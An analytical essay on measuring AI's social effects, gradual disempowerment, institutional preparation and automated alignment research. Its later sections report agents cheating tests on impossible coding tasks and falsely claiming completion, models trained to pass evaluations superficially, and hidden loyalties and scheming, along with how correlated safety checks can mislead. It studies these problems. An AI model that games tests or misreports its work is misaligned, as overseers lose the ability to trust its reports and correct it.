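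In the framing trap, engineers test the software and forget the people who act on its output. Suppose a program recommends releasing 60% of black defendants and 60% of white defendants. If judges overrule 30% of those recommendations for black defendants and 10% for white defendants, and otherwise follow the program, courts will release 42% of black defendants and 54% of white defendants. The program would pass a test for equal release rates even though the courts' decisions would fail it. An assistant that adds a warning to every medical answer could fail in the same way if nobody reads the warnings.

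The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting with different needs. The same code can sort job applicants and defendants, which look like the same task to a programmer, but wrongly labeling a defendant dangerous keeps a person in jail, which is far worse than the hour an employer loses interviewing an unsuitable candidate. Similarly, a dependence test that works for university students could mislead a company that uses it on widowers in their eighties, for whom talking less with other people may matter far more than losing writing skill.

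The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture a concept like fairness. Journalists at ProPublica showed that a court risk score called COMPAS made errors at different rates for different groups. The company behind it replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Both are recognisable ideas of fairness, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them. Selbst and colleagues add that whether an act is legal often depends on the reasons for it as well as the results. For example, firing someone is illegal if the reason is their race but may be legal otherwise. Reasons also matter for dependence on an assistant, since two people may use one in identical ways even though one decided to hand over her accounts and the other drifted into it.

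New technology also changes the behaviour of the people around it, and designers who ignore this fall into the ripple effect trap. A judge may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or may resent it. Over time, courts may care more about the risk of reoffending and less about rehabilitation, because the software scores only the first. AI assistants may change what employers expect. A French freelance software engineer told Anthropic that AI hadn't changed his balance of work and rest: "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place." A test of how quickly he finishes a task would record a large benefit, even though that balance is the same.

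Finally, the solutionism trap is overlooking answers that don't involve technology. Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing a court date is partly a sign of being poor. If people miss hearings because they can't afford the bus, a free ticket may do more good than a better prediction of who will miss them.

These warnings are useful, but it isn't obvious when an engineer has done enough to heed them. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can include the whole of society in a test, and suggest including at least one technical element and one social one. That standard is too easy to meet, since the trial with 900 office workers would meet it without covering what their employers do.

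### Testing the model, its users and everyone else

Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, organise the work into three levels, each of which takes in more of the surroundings. For dependence, the tests might look like this:

| Level | What researchers study | A possible test of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model by itself | How often it does a pupil's homework instead of helping her work it out |
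| Human interaction | People using the model | The six-month trial with office workers |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Whether unaided exam results fall in regions where assistants spread fastest |

Researchers can work on all three levels at once. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck (2025)* describes the levels in nearly the same terms two years later.

The third level is necessary because some effects are too small to see in a trial. Suppose an assistant raises the share of people with a compulsive habit from 1% to 1.2%. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, that is a difference of two people, which could easily be chance. Among 100 million users, it is 200,000 more people with the habit. Causes are harder to identify at this level, though, because exam results, for example, also depend on funding, teachers and whatever else changed that year.

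The levels are most useful together. Engineers can't run a six-month trial for every version of a model, but they can run a capability test in an afternoon. If trials show that people lose more skill with models that do the homework outright, the capability test becomes a reasonable substitute for a trial. It stays reasonable only if engineers don't train the model to pass it, because a model trained that way might learn to ask the pupil one token question and then do her homework anyway. Leike gave the same warning about detectors for deception.

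In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they could find. Tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters of the evaluations covered text, four covered audio and none covered video. Even popular subjects had large gaps. They found 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, but these largely ignored traits such as age, religion and social class. The survey is three years old, so it doesn't show how rare such tests are now. An obvious reason for the shortage is that a trial needs several hundred people and half a year, whereas a capability test needs only a computer.

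Weidinger and colleagues point out that every evaluation ends by comparing a number with some standard of what is good or safe enough. Someone still has to choose that standard. If a trial finds that 5% of users tried to cut back and failed, the result doesn't determine whether 5% is too many.

### What alignment papers aim at

Every test needs a stated target, but researchers often don't state one. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews how researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, specify what their systems should align to. The paper uses "sociotechnical alignment" for work on socially desirable AI behaviour, which is narrower than making a system and its whole social setting safe.

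They ask for four things, which they call dimensions. The alignment target is the behaviour a researcher wants from the system. The normative concept is the standard that makes this behaviour desirable. It may be a value such as equality, a norm such as disclosing sources, or a moral judgement such as that lying is wrong. The methodology is how the researcher trains or tests for the behaviour, and the theoretical framework is the reason for these choices. If the concern is dependence, the target might be an assistant that helps pupils work out answers themselves, and the normative concept might be the value of independent thought. The methodology might be a six-month trial. The theoretical framework might be Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which psychologists use to compare what people care about across cultures.

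Dönmez and Falenska began with 37,260 entries from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on computational linguistics, dated from 2022 to early August 2025. They kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two keywords, such as "align", "value" and "moral". They sorted these by topic and dropped the groups that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or writing code, which left 790. (They report in their appendix that this step removed 373 papers, but 1,089 minus 790 is 299.) Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 papers were about alignment and that 291 of those had a social side. Removing the ten that went beyond text left 281.

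The students practised labelling 100 papers before dividing up the rest. On the first 50, their average agreement about whether a paper was about alignment was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.80 on the next 50. Agreement about whether a paper had a social side rose from 0.57 to 0.73. These final scores are decent, though one pair of students reached only 0.59 on the social question. The scores don't cover the students' labels for each paper's target, and many of the results depend on those labels.

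The most common of those labels was "underspecified". The students gave it to 69 of the 281 papers, about a quarter, because the abstract didn't make clear what the authors wanted the system to do. Some of these papers may explain it later. But Dönmez and Falenska closely read all the papers that their software had grouped under values, morals or culture, and found that many were vague in the full text too. Some researchers measured "values" with established psychological surveys, while others used the word for any pattern they found in people's ratings or inside the network. Many papers didn't say clearly whose values they meant. So researchers who have collected only people's preferences shouldn't claim to have aligned a model with human values.

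Dönmez and Falenska also conclude that the literature concentrates on technical matters and safety, and contains comparatively little on whether systems fit the values and morals of whole populations. Their own counts make this hard to judge. Besides the students' labels, they had software sort the 281 papers into ten clusters according to the words in the abstracts:

| Subject | Papers by students' labels | Papers by software's clusters |
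|---|---|---|
| Safety | 62 | 32 |
| Culture | 33 | 16 |
| Personalisation | 31 | 25 |
| Morals | 26 | 22 |
| Bias | 19 | 45 |
| Values | 15 | 28 |

A paper could have several labels but only one cluster, which explains some of the differences. Even so, one method yields nearly twice as many safety papers as the other. The clusters for values, morals and culture contain 66 papers in total, twice as many as the safety cluster but less than a quarter of the corpus. Some of these papers study the values a model expresses rather than those of any population. The finding may therefore be right, but Dönmez and Falenska would need to count the papers on populations separately to show it.

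A bigger limit is that the corpus comes from one field. An economist's paper on who gains from AI, a clinical trial of dependence or a political scientist's study of public trust would normally appear elsewhere, and many machine learning papers appear at other conferences. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge this and their restriction to English. Their keyword search also found the stem "sociotech" in only four abstracts in the archive for those years, so hardly any of the 281 papers are labelled sociotechnical. The review is good evidence about how language researchers specify their aims, but it can't show that population-level values get little attention in research as a whole.

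### Interviews with 81,000 users

Companies can also ask people directly about AI's effects on them. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude. It asked what they wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what worried them, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. The interviews involved 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Other versions of Claude sorted the answers into categories, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026, as The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports.

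When Claude asked people how AI could develop in ways they wouldn't want, 22% raised a loss of human autonomy, 16% a decline in people's thinking and 11% isolation or dependence. Anthropic also looked for subjects that came up anywhere in an interview. A third of people mentioned AI's benefits for learning, and nearly all of them had seen these benefits themselves. About 17% mentioned a decline in thinking, and slightly less than half of them had seen it. Teachers and academics were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to have seen it, presumably in their students, while only 4% of tradespeople had. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

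The totals depend on which parts of the interview Claude used. It counted 27% of participants as worried about unreliability when it used only their answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when it used the whole interview.

With 80,508 people, the margin of error from chance is about a third of a percentage point. But the participants chose to take part, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. If 10% of Claude's users are dependent on it, they will make up 18% of participants if they are twice as likely as other users to accept an interview with Claude, and 5% if they are half as likely. The sample is also mostly missing people who gave up AI because it harmed them and people who never used it. Anthropic notes that its participants had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have affected what they said about fears.

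A sample like this can show what kinds of effects exist. One Korean user said he had talked to Claude when he should have talked to a friend, and that he lost the friend. A psychologist defining dependence could take an indicator from his account. Comparisons within the sample are also useful. Differences in who volunteered would have to be quite unusual to produce the large gap between teachers and tradespeople, though teachers also have more chances to watch other people think. The interviews can't establish how common dependence is among users, which would require a random sample, or whether AI caused it, which would require a comparison with similar people who didn't use the assistant.

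### Measuring the effects of a system that doesn't exist yet

Weidinger and colleagues accept that researchers may not know an AI system's direct effects on society until after its release. To get evidence earlier, they suggest forecasts, simulations, comparisons with similar technologies, pilot studies and staged releases. How well these methods would work for superintelligence depends on the effect being studied.

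Effects that depend mainly on people are the easiest to study now. To find out how people treat an adviser that is almost never wrong, researchers could pick 200 questions with known answers, give those answers to an ordinary model, and have it advise people correctly 199 times and wrongly once. The share of people who catch the mistake would measure how much they still check the advice. Researchers can also measure how quickly radiologists or programmers lose skills they no longer practise, and there is no reason to expect them to forget more slowly if a smarter system takes over the work. As with the debate experiments, bad results are easier to extend to more capable systems than good ones.

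Effects on whole societies are much harder to test. A company that pilots a system might double its profits by taking customers from rivals that don't have it. That advantage would disappear if every company had the system, and researchers would have learned little from the pilot about wages or prices. Comparisons with earlier technologies are also limited, because none of those technologies could do most intellectual work better than people. Researchers can use simulations to explore what might happen under stated assumptions, but Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that simulated people weren't yet reliable enough to support decisions about AI systems. There is also no society with a superintelligence to check the simulations against.

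Some effects may have no early version that researchers can usefully study. Researchers can track how much computing power each company controls, but they can't infer from that what a company would do if it alone had a superintelligence. Staged release offers the most direct evidence, because researchers can observe what happens when people use the real system. It works well for a chatbot that a company can withdraw if it causes problems. Before releasing a superintelligence to its first users, the company would need good evidence that it could still withdraw the system afterward.

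## Preparing institutions as well as models

A company might have the technical means to withdraw a superintelligence but be unable to do so in practice because hospitals, banks and government offices had come to depend on it. Economists, lawyers and political scientists study the contracts, budgets and laws that largely determine how deep that dependence goes. According to one influential argument, things could go badly wrong for society even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

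### How people could lose influence without any system disobeying

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people steer them. People do this deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because nothing runs without their work. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want an income, and you have the money because somebody needs your work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

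Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost all of this work. A firm that keeps human managers will make decisions more slowly than its rivals. It will also have costs that don't apply to AI systems, such as minimum wages and social security contributions. Young people who see this coming have less reason to train for the jobs, which leaves employers with even fewer good alternatives to AI. Each replacement is a sensible business decision, but together they mean that money stops flowing mainly to workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want.

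Dean Ball makes a similar argument about government in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). Ball heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and used to advise the White House on AI policy. He writes that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, officials to run the bureaucracy, and workers to pay taxes. Autonomous machines could replace the soldiers and officials, and a state could tax data centres instead of wages.

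This would weaken people's bargaining power, as a hypothetical example shows. A government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 of them from wages. If a quarter of workers strike for the year, it loses 20% of its income, so it has to listen to them. After automation it collects 300 units, of which only 15 come from wages, and the same strike costs it just over 1%. The strikers have lost nearly all their leverage, even though the constitution hasn't changed and every AI system has followed its instructions.

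People could try to use their votes to protect their wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder over time, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. People who lose economic power therefore lose political power too, which makes further economic losses harder to prevent.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways AI could disempower people. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy does. Growth is high, so the change is easy to miss. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford basic needs in a rich economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how absolute disempowerment could happen and places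 much of the remedy outside the model, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that methods for aligning individual AI systems aren't enough. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

### Reasons to doubt it

Machines have replaced workers since the first power looms, and people have mostly ended up richer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum was worth doing, and an AI system may do both. They take this point from the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who call it worker-replacing technological change. The argument works well for superintelligence, but less well for any system that leaves people a lot of valuable work.

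A better objection is that people can have influence without being needed as workers. Pensioners don't work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil money began to fill the treasury. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so both systems still depend on people's labour. Norway's experience does suggest that good institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are in place before the money arrives, which is a reason to start building them early.

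*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because data centres need electricity, building permits and paying customers, which a country with mass unemployment may not supply reliably. A slump or a wave of riots could therefore slow AI down before people had lost control. But this would be a terrible way to get safety, and a government with automated police might carry on developing AI anyway.

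Ball shares the worry but thinks that people have exaggerated the speed. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that if people who expected AI to displace humans had been given a description of today's systems five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is decent evidence that employers adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. It is weaker evidence of where the process ends, because employers still need people for most work. Ball conceded in the same lecture that he might be wrong, and said that many of liberalism's basic principles may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones.

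### The Coalition's case for "reverse alignment"

In the summer of 2026, the Sociotechnical Grand Challenges Coalition, a group of 23 people from research, industry, government and charities, backed a long list of repairs to institutions. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an article by Glen Weyl, James Evans and Chris White in the magazine *Noema*, sets out the list. Weyl and White work at Microsoft Research, and Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who also does research at Google.

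Weyl and colleagues open with a recent US government order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled the models for every customer. Weyl and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is improving much faster than the institutions that govern it.

They call their remedy reverse alignment, which means redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that a society can use AI safely and share the benefits widely. The name is slightly unfortunate, since it could suggest that people should adapt themselves to the machines. The twelve challenges mostly aim at the opposite:

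| Challenge | Problem | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | AI can fake documents and personas | Credentials that prove someone is a unique human without revealing who |
| Privacy | AI can build a profile from scattered data | Proof of age that reveals nothing else |
| Provenance | Fake images and videos look real | Signed records of how someone made or edited a file |
| Data value | Creators earn little from training data | Collective licensing, as in music |
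| Cooperation between agents | Agents try to help anyone, so strangers can trick them | Trust that agents earn through small exchanges |
| Shared understanding | Social media hides who else sees and accepts a post | Labels showing which communities a post unites or divides |
| Democracy | Elections and polls convey little of what people think | Permanent civil servants for public participation |
| Workplaces | Firms add AI to old routines | Teams that form around each task |
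| Law and liberties | AI makes surveillance and enforcement cheap | Permanent audit trails for government decisions made with AI |
| Research | AI-written papers swamp peer review | AI tools that help to sort them |
| Education | Students can submit good work they don't understand | Separate tests with and without AI |
| Job transitions | Support systems expect mass layoffs at one employer | Records of skills that employers in any state can read |

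Most of this is work for legislatures, schools and employers, but a few items would change what engineers build. For example, when an agent trained to be helpful to everyone arranges a business deal for its user, the other company's agent may get it to reveal the highest price the user would pay. Weyl and colleagues want agents to begin with small exchanges, keep track of who has proved reliable, and share more as trust grows. Engineers would have to train agents to be less helpful to strangers, which is partly a question of whom an agent serves.

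They support their case with five historical precedents, including the reforms that followed American industrialisation and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. The most instructive is India Stack, a set of public digital services built around Aadhaar, a biometric identity system that covers over 1.3 billion people. It gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking. But when the system failed to recognise someone, it could deny them food rations or a pension, and this happened disproportionately to low-caste, tribal and migrant communities. An engineer could have measured the error rate in advance, but someone who knew how Indian welfare offices work would have been more likely to ask what an error would mean for a hungry family.

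Weyl and colleagues chose mostly successes, so we can't tell from these precedents how often ambitious institutional reform works. They do mention a failure, the "smart cities" of a decade ago, most of which struggled to deliver what their backers promised. White's laboratory also builds the kind of tools the essay recommends. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but an outside group might have weighed them differently. Weyl and colleagues don't rank their twelve recommendations, so a government that can afford only three gets little help in choosing.

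### Is spending as lopsided as the Coalition claims?

Weyl and colleagues write that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, "a tiny fraction" goes to the institutions, education and civic organisations needed to absorb it, but they give no figure or source. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), which announces a discussion between members of the Coalition, uses alignment spending as the comparison instead, claiming that billions go into aligning AI with human values and almost nothing into preparing institutions. It also gives no figure.

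The comparison with capability is easy to believe, because chips and data centres are extremely expensive. The comparison with alignment is much more doubtful. Governments spend enormous sums on schools, courts and unemployment insurance, all of which are on the Coalition's list. If all this spending counts as preparing society, it far exceeds what companies spend on alignment, but if only money for adapting to AI counts, the total may well be tiny. The Coalition would have to say which it means before anyone could check the comparison.

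Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that society spends too little on preparation. Good preparation might be cheap compared with the technology, since a data centre costs billions, while lawyers could draft a good law on audit trails for perhaps a few million. To make a stronger case, researchers could estimate what an adequate system would cost for one item, such as job transitions, and compare that with the current budget.

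### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

The Coalition complains that AI leaders discuss society in lists of things to "reimagine", citing an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example. This complaint is a little harsh. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) does name five policy areas that need re-imagining, from tax to geopolitics, but he also proposes that a regulator like the one for American aviation should test the most advanced models and be able to block their release. Anthropic published a legislative proposal and a policy framework for job losses alongside the essay.

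OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the twelve-page paper proposes a public wealth fund that pays every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, higher taxes on capital gains, and trials of a four-day week on full pay. The fund would answer part of the disempowerment argument by giving people an income that doesn't depend on their labour. It wouldn't restore their leverage, because people who live on payments from a fund can't threaten to withhold anything. OpenAI also didn't say who would pay for the fund.

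A few of the paper's ideas would affect engineers' work. Companies would audit models for hidden loyalties, where a model secretly serves a person or faction. They would also report near misses, such as worrying reasoning inside a model that hadn't yet caused harm. To look for hidden loyalties, engineers need to know who could gain power from a model and how, which a political scientist can help them work out.

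Ball developed his Harvard lecture into *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 with a note that the views were his own. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can, even people using AI. Human involvement only slows the company down, so its managers hand control to the AI systems. If this happens everywhere, markets may end up serving machines at least as much as people. Ball thinks many in the AI industry quietly regard this outcome as inevitable, and he rejects it.

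It is hard to know how many people hold a view that mostly goes unspoken. Zhou (2026), a critic of these ideas, gives examples in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* of people who come close to stating it. Elon Musk has described being a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence as a good fate for humanity, and the blogger Scott Alexander would let an AI arrange the universe as it saw fit if it were godlike and benevolent, which is a very demanding condition. Others in the industry publicly reject the idea. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. But Ball's imaginary managers could hand over control without wanting to, because they would otherwise lose to competitors who had already done so, and changing their opinions wouldn't remove that pressure.

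Ball's most useful idea for engineers is what his August post calls bounded legibility. When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, investigators should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. Ball also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. These two aims conflict whenever an anonymous user's agent does something dangerous. Lawyers would have to define "high-stakes", and engineers would have to build agents that can prove someone is responsible for them without always revealing who.

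The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, an opinion piece hostile to the lecture, claims that Ball's remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and create a monopoly that presumably includes OpenAI. This claim conflicts with Ball's written principle that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy. But the objection raises a real difficulty, because any effective limit on dangerous AI still leaves some people with access to the technology that others are denied.

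### A limit on how smart superintelligence may become

On 30 November 2026, four years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* credits it to chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company. The essay calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits would relax as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

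Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. In 2023 OpenAI asked how to make systems much smarter than people follow human intent, and called this a machine learning problem. It now accepts that solving it might not be enough. The essay concludes that how far AI should exceed people is a question "that society must answer", but it proposes no vote, court or other procedure. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as saying that monitorability and alignment will limit progress for now, and that society's decision will come soon.

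OpenAI favours perplexity, along with other evaluations, for comparing models with the thresholds. It calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually follow get an average probability of 1 in 10 (using the geometric mean), the perplexity is 10.

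Perplexity is easy to compute and track, but it is an awkward basis for a law or treaty. Weather reports are easier to predict than poems, so rival companies would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data. Extra training or better tools can also make an agent far more capable without improving its perplexity. And people don't read by assigning probabilities to the next word, so there is no obvious human score for a limit "relative to people". A law or treaty would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations, and choosing them is the sort of measurement problem that social scientists know well.

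OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Under such a rule, a developer might have to give up a training method that made its model more capable but its reasoning unreadable. No developer wants to do this alone, because careful companies bear the burden of safety while everyone benefits. OpenAI says its own pause in training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

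The three sets of proposals contain different mixtures of research, advocacy and engineering:

| | Research | Policy advocacy | Changes to technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April paper | Little; OpenAI calls the ideas exploratory | Wealth fund, taxes, trials of a shorter week | Audits for hidden loyalties, reports of near misses |
| Ball's essays | A plan to study firms, law and the balance of power | Human primacy, narrow collective action | Agents whose risky actions lead back to a responsible person |
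| OpenAI's November essay | A published record of its models' perplexity | Shared standards and limits on superintelligence | Keeping models monitorable |

The research column has the least in it. Ball's team began publishing only in August, and its first post mostly sets out questions. For now, OpenAI's proposals for society rest on arguments and historical comparisons, much as the Coalition's do.

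### What Anthropic's staff expect and the public doesn't

How urgent all this looks depends on how fast someone expects AI to improve. In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its employees with the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August, weighted to represent the country, and that Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in the same month. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, from an Italian and a Chinese technology site, give further results:

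| Expectation | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI able to carry out a research study by itself by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| Average share of their own work AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Median economic growth implied for 2030 | 5.4% | 17.1% |
| US unemployment in 2030, according to most | About 8% or lower (workers) | Above 12% |

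An economy that grows by 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years, while one that grows by 5.4% takes about 13. Growth last year was 2.2%, so even the public expects unusually fast growth.

Anthropic's staff may know more, because they can try unreleased models and have bigger budgets for using AI. But TecnoAndroid points out that the two groups mostly agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each think a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study like a qualified professional. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, and experience with AI accounts for only part of that disagreement. Americans in technical jobs who use AI regularly expect it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030. That is 12 points above the average for all workers, but the gap between that average and Anthropic's staff is 47 points.

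Anthropic's staff may also expect more from AI because people who think it will transform the world are more likely to apply for a job there, and because the company's value depends on AI continuing to improve. Neither fact makes them wrong. They have watched several generations of models arrive, and the public may be moving toward their view. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, a larger increase than chance would normally produce.

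Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so changes inside it may show what comes next elsewhere. This may be true of other software companies, but a hospital or a town council has older computers, stricter rules and staff who didn't choose their jobs because of AI. Anthropic's employees also see AI from a company that is doing well. Most of them expect national unemployment above 12% by 2030, but 95% expect Anthropic to employ more people within a year. Someone planning for society from inside such a company could easily overestimate how quickly change will come elsewhere, and might also underestimate how bad it feels to lose a job to AI.

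Although the public expects less disruption than Anthropic's staff do, 64% of the almost 52,000 Americans in Anthropic's earlier survey worried that AI would take people's jobs, as The Decoder reports. But most voters don't expect the disruption that Anthropic's staff foresee, so a government that wanted to prepare for it would be asking them to pay for insurance they don't expect to need. If the government waited until voters expected the disruption, it might be too late to build anything good.

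The survey also suggests a way around this. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. So the groups disagree more about how capable AI will become than about how a given level of capability would affect unemployment. They could support the same plan if it took effect only under specified conditions. OpenAI's April paper proposes something like this, with cash assistance and training vouchers that start automatically when warning indicators pass a set level and stop when conditions improve.

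Economists would have to choose the indicators carefully. Unemployment is the obvious one. Measures triggered at 10% unemployment would cost little if the public is right, and would start in time if Anthropic's staff are right. But the unemployment rate would miss relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their influence shrinks. A government could also watch the share of its revenue that comes from wages, which falls from 80% to 5% in the invented example above.

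## What automated alignment research does to the social questions

Someone has to choose these indicators, define unhealthy dependence and decide how much say the public gets. This work is slow, and people may want to postpone it until AI can help. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, AI systems would do most of the alignment research, and a system that can do that might also help with economics, law and ethics. How well this would work depends on how automated researchers handle questions when there is no agreed way to judge the answers.

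### Tasks that people judge badly

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has an answer that experts can check and agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. For example, researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful system would betray its users by giving it the chance. They have to test it in artificial settings or study weaker models, then judge how far the results apply to the powerful system in real use.

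Scientists have often been bad at such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light supposedly travelled, without good evidence. They corrected the mistake because they kept running experiments. An alignment team might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous system, when it may be too late to correct it.

AI agents trained to win reviewers' approval have the weakness that Leike saw in human feedback, since the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent writes 100 flawed papers, 80 with obvious flaws and 20 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious flaws and 25% of the subtle ones. Nineteen flawed papers get through. After training on the reviewers' verdicts, the agent writes only 50 flawed papers, but 40 of them have subtle flaws, and about 30 get through. The agent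 makes half as many mistakes, yet more of them end up in the accepted research. (The numbers are invented, and the result depends on training replacing obvious flaws with subtle ones rather than removing both.)

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and a human reviewer might not think to check for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for.

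There is some evidence for these worries, since agents do sometimes fake success when they can't achieve it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people can still catch most such errors fairly easily, so the claim that later ones will be hard to catch is a forecast, though a plausible one.

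The argument applies directly to social questions of fact, such as whether an assistant weakens its users' writing, which have right answers that people may misjudge. But the question of how much skill people should give up to save time has no answer that everyone accepts. An agent that learns from reviewers' verdicts on that question will absorb their values and may present them as a finding. A reader would then see a recommended limit on lost skill with no sign that anyone had made a moral choice.

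One possible solution is to train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over to the harder one. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and perhaps learn what makes models honest. But if the tests don't measure honesty, the agent will only learn to predict the results of bad tests. To check whether the skill had carried over, researchers would still have to grade work on the harder task, which was the original problem.

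Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks much alignment research resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. Companies that want to automate other sciences also have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem, though he grants that the solutions could come too late for alignment. His comparison is less reassuring about social questions, because disputes over what people owe each other are much closer to philosophy than to biology.

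### When five checks are worth one

Someone who combines correct studies badly can still reach a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be unreliable.

Suppose five checks each give the right verdict on a system 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single check.

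The difference is even larger when the checks are unanimous. If the odds that the system is safe start out even, and each check is equally good at recognising safe and unsafe systems, then each independent pass multiplies the odds of safety by four, and five passes raise them to 1,024 to 1. Five passes from checks that share every error raise them to only 4 to 1. A manager who receives five passes can't tell from the verdicts whether the checks were independent or shared every error.

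Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Suppose each check is still right 80% of the time, but a shared false assumption makes them all wrong in one case out of ten, and their other errors are independent. A majority of five will then be right about 89% of the time, and adding more checks can never raise this above 90%. Automated researchers could easily run a thousand checks, and that number would make the result look more reliable than it is.

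Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share errors, and so are human reviewers with the same background. In a LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter gives the simpler case of three projects that use the same dataset and all fail if something is wrong with it.

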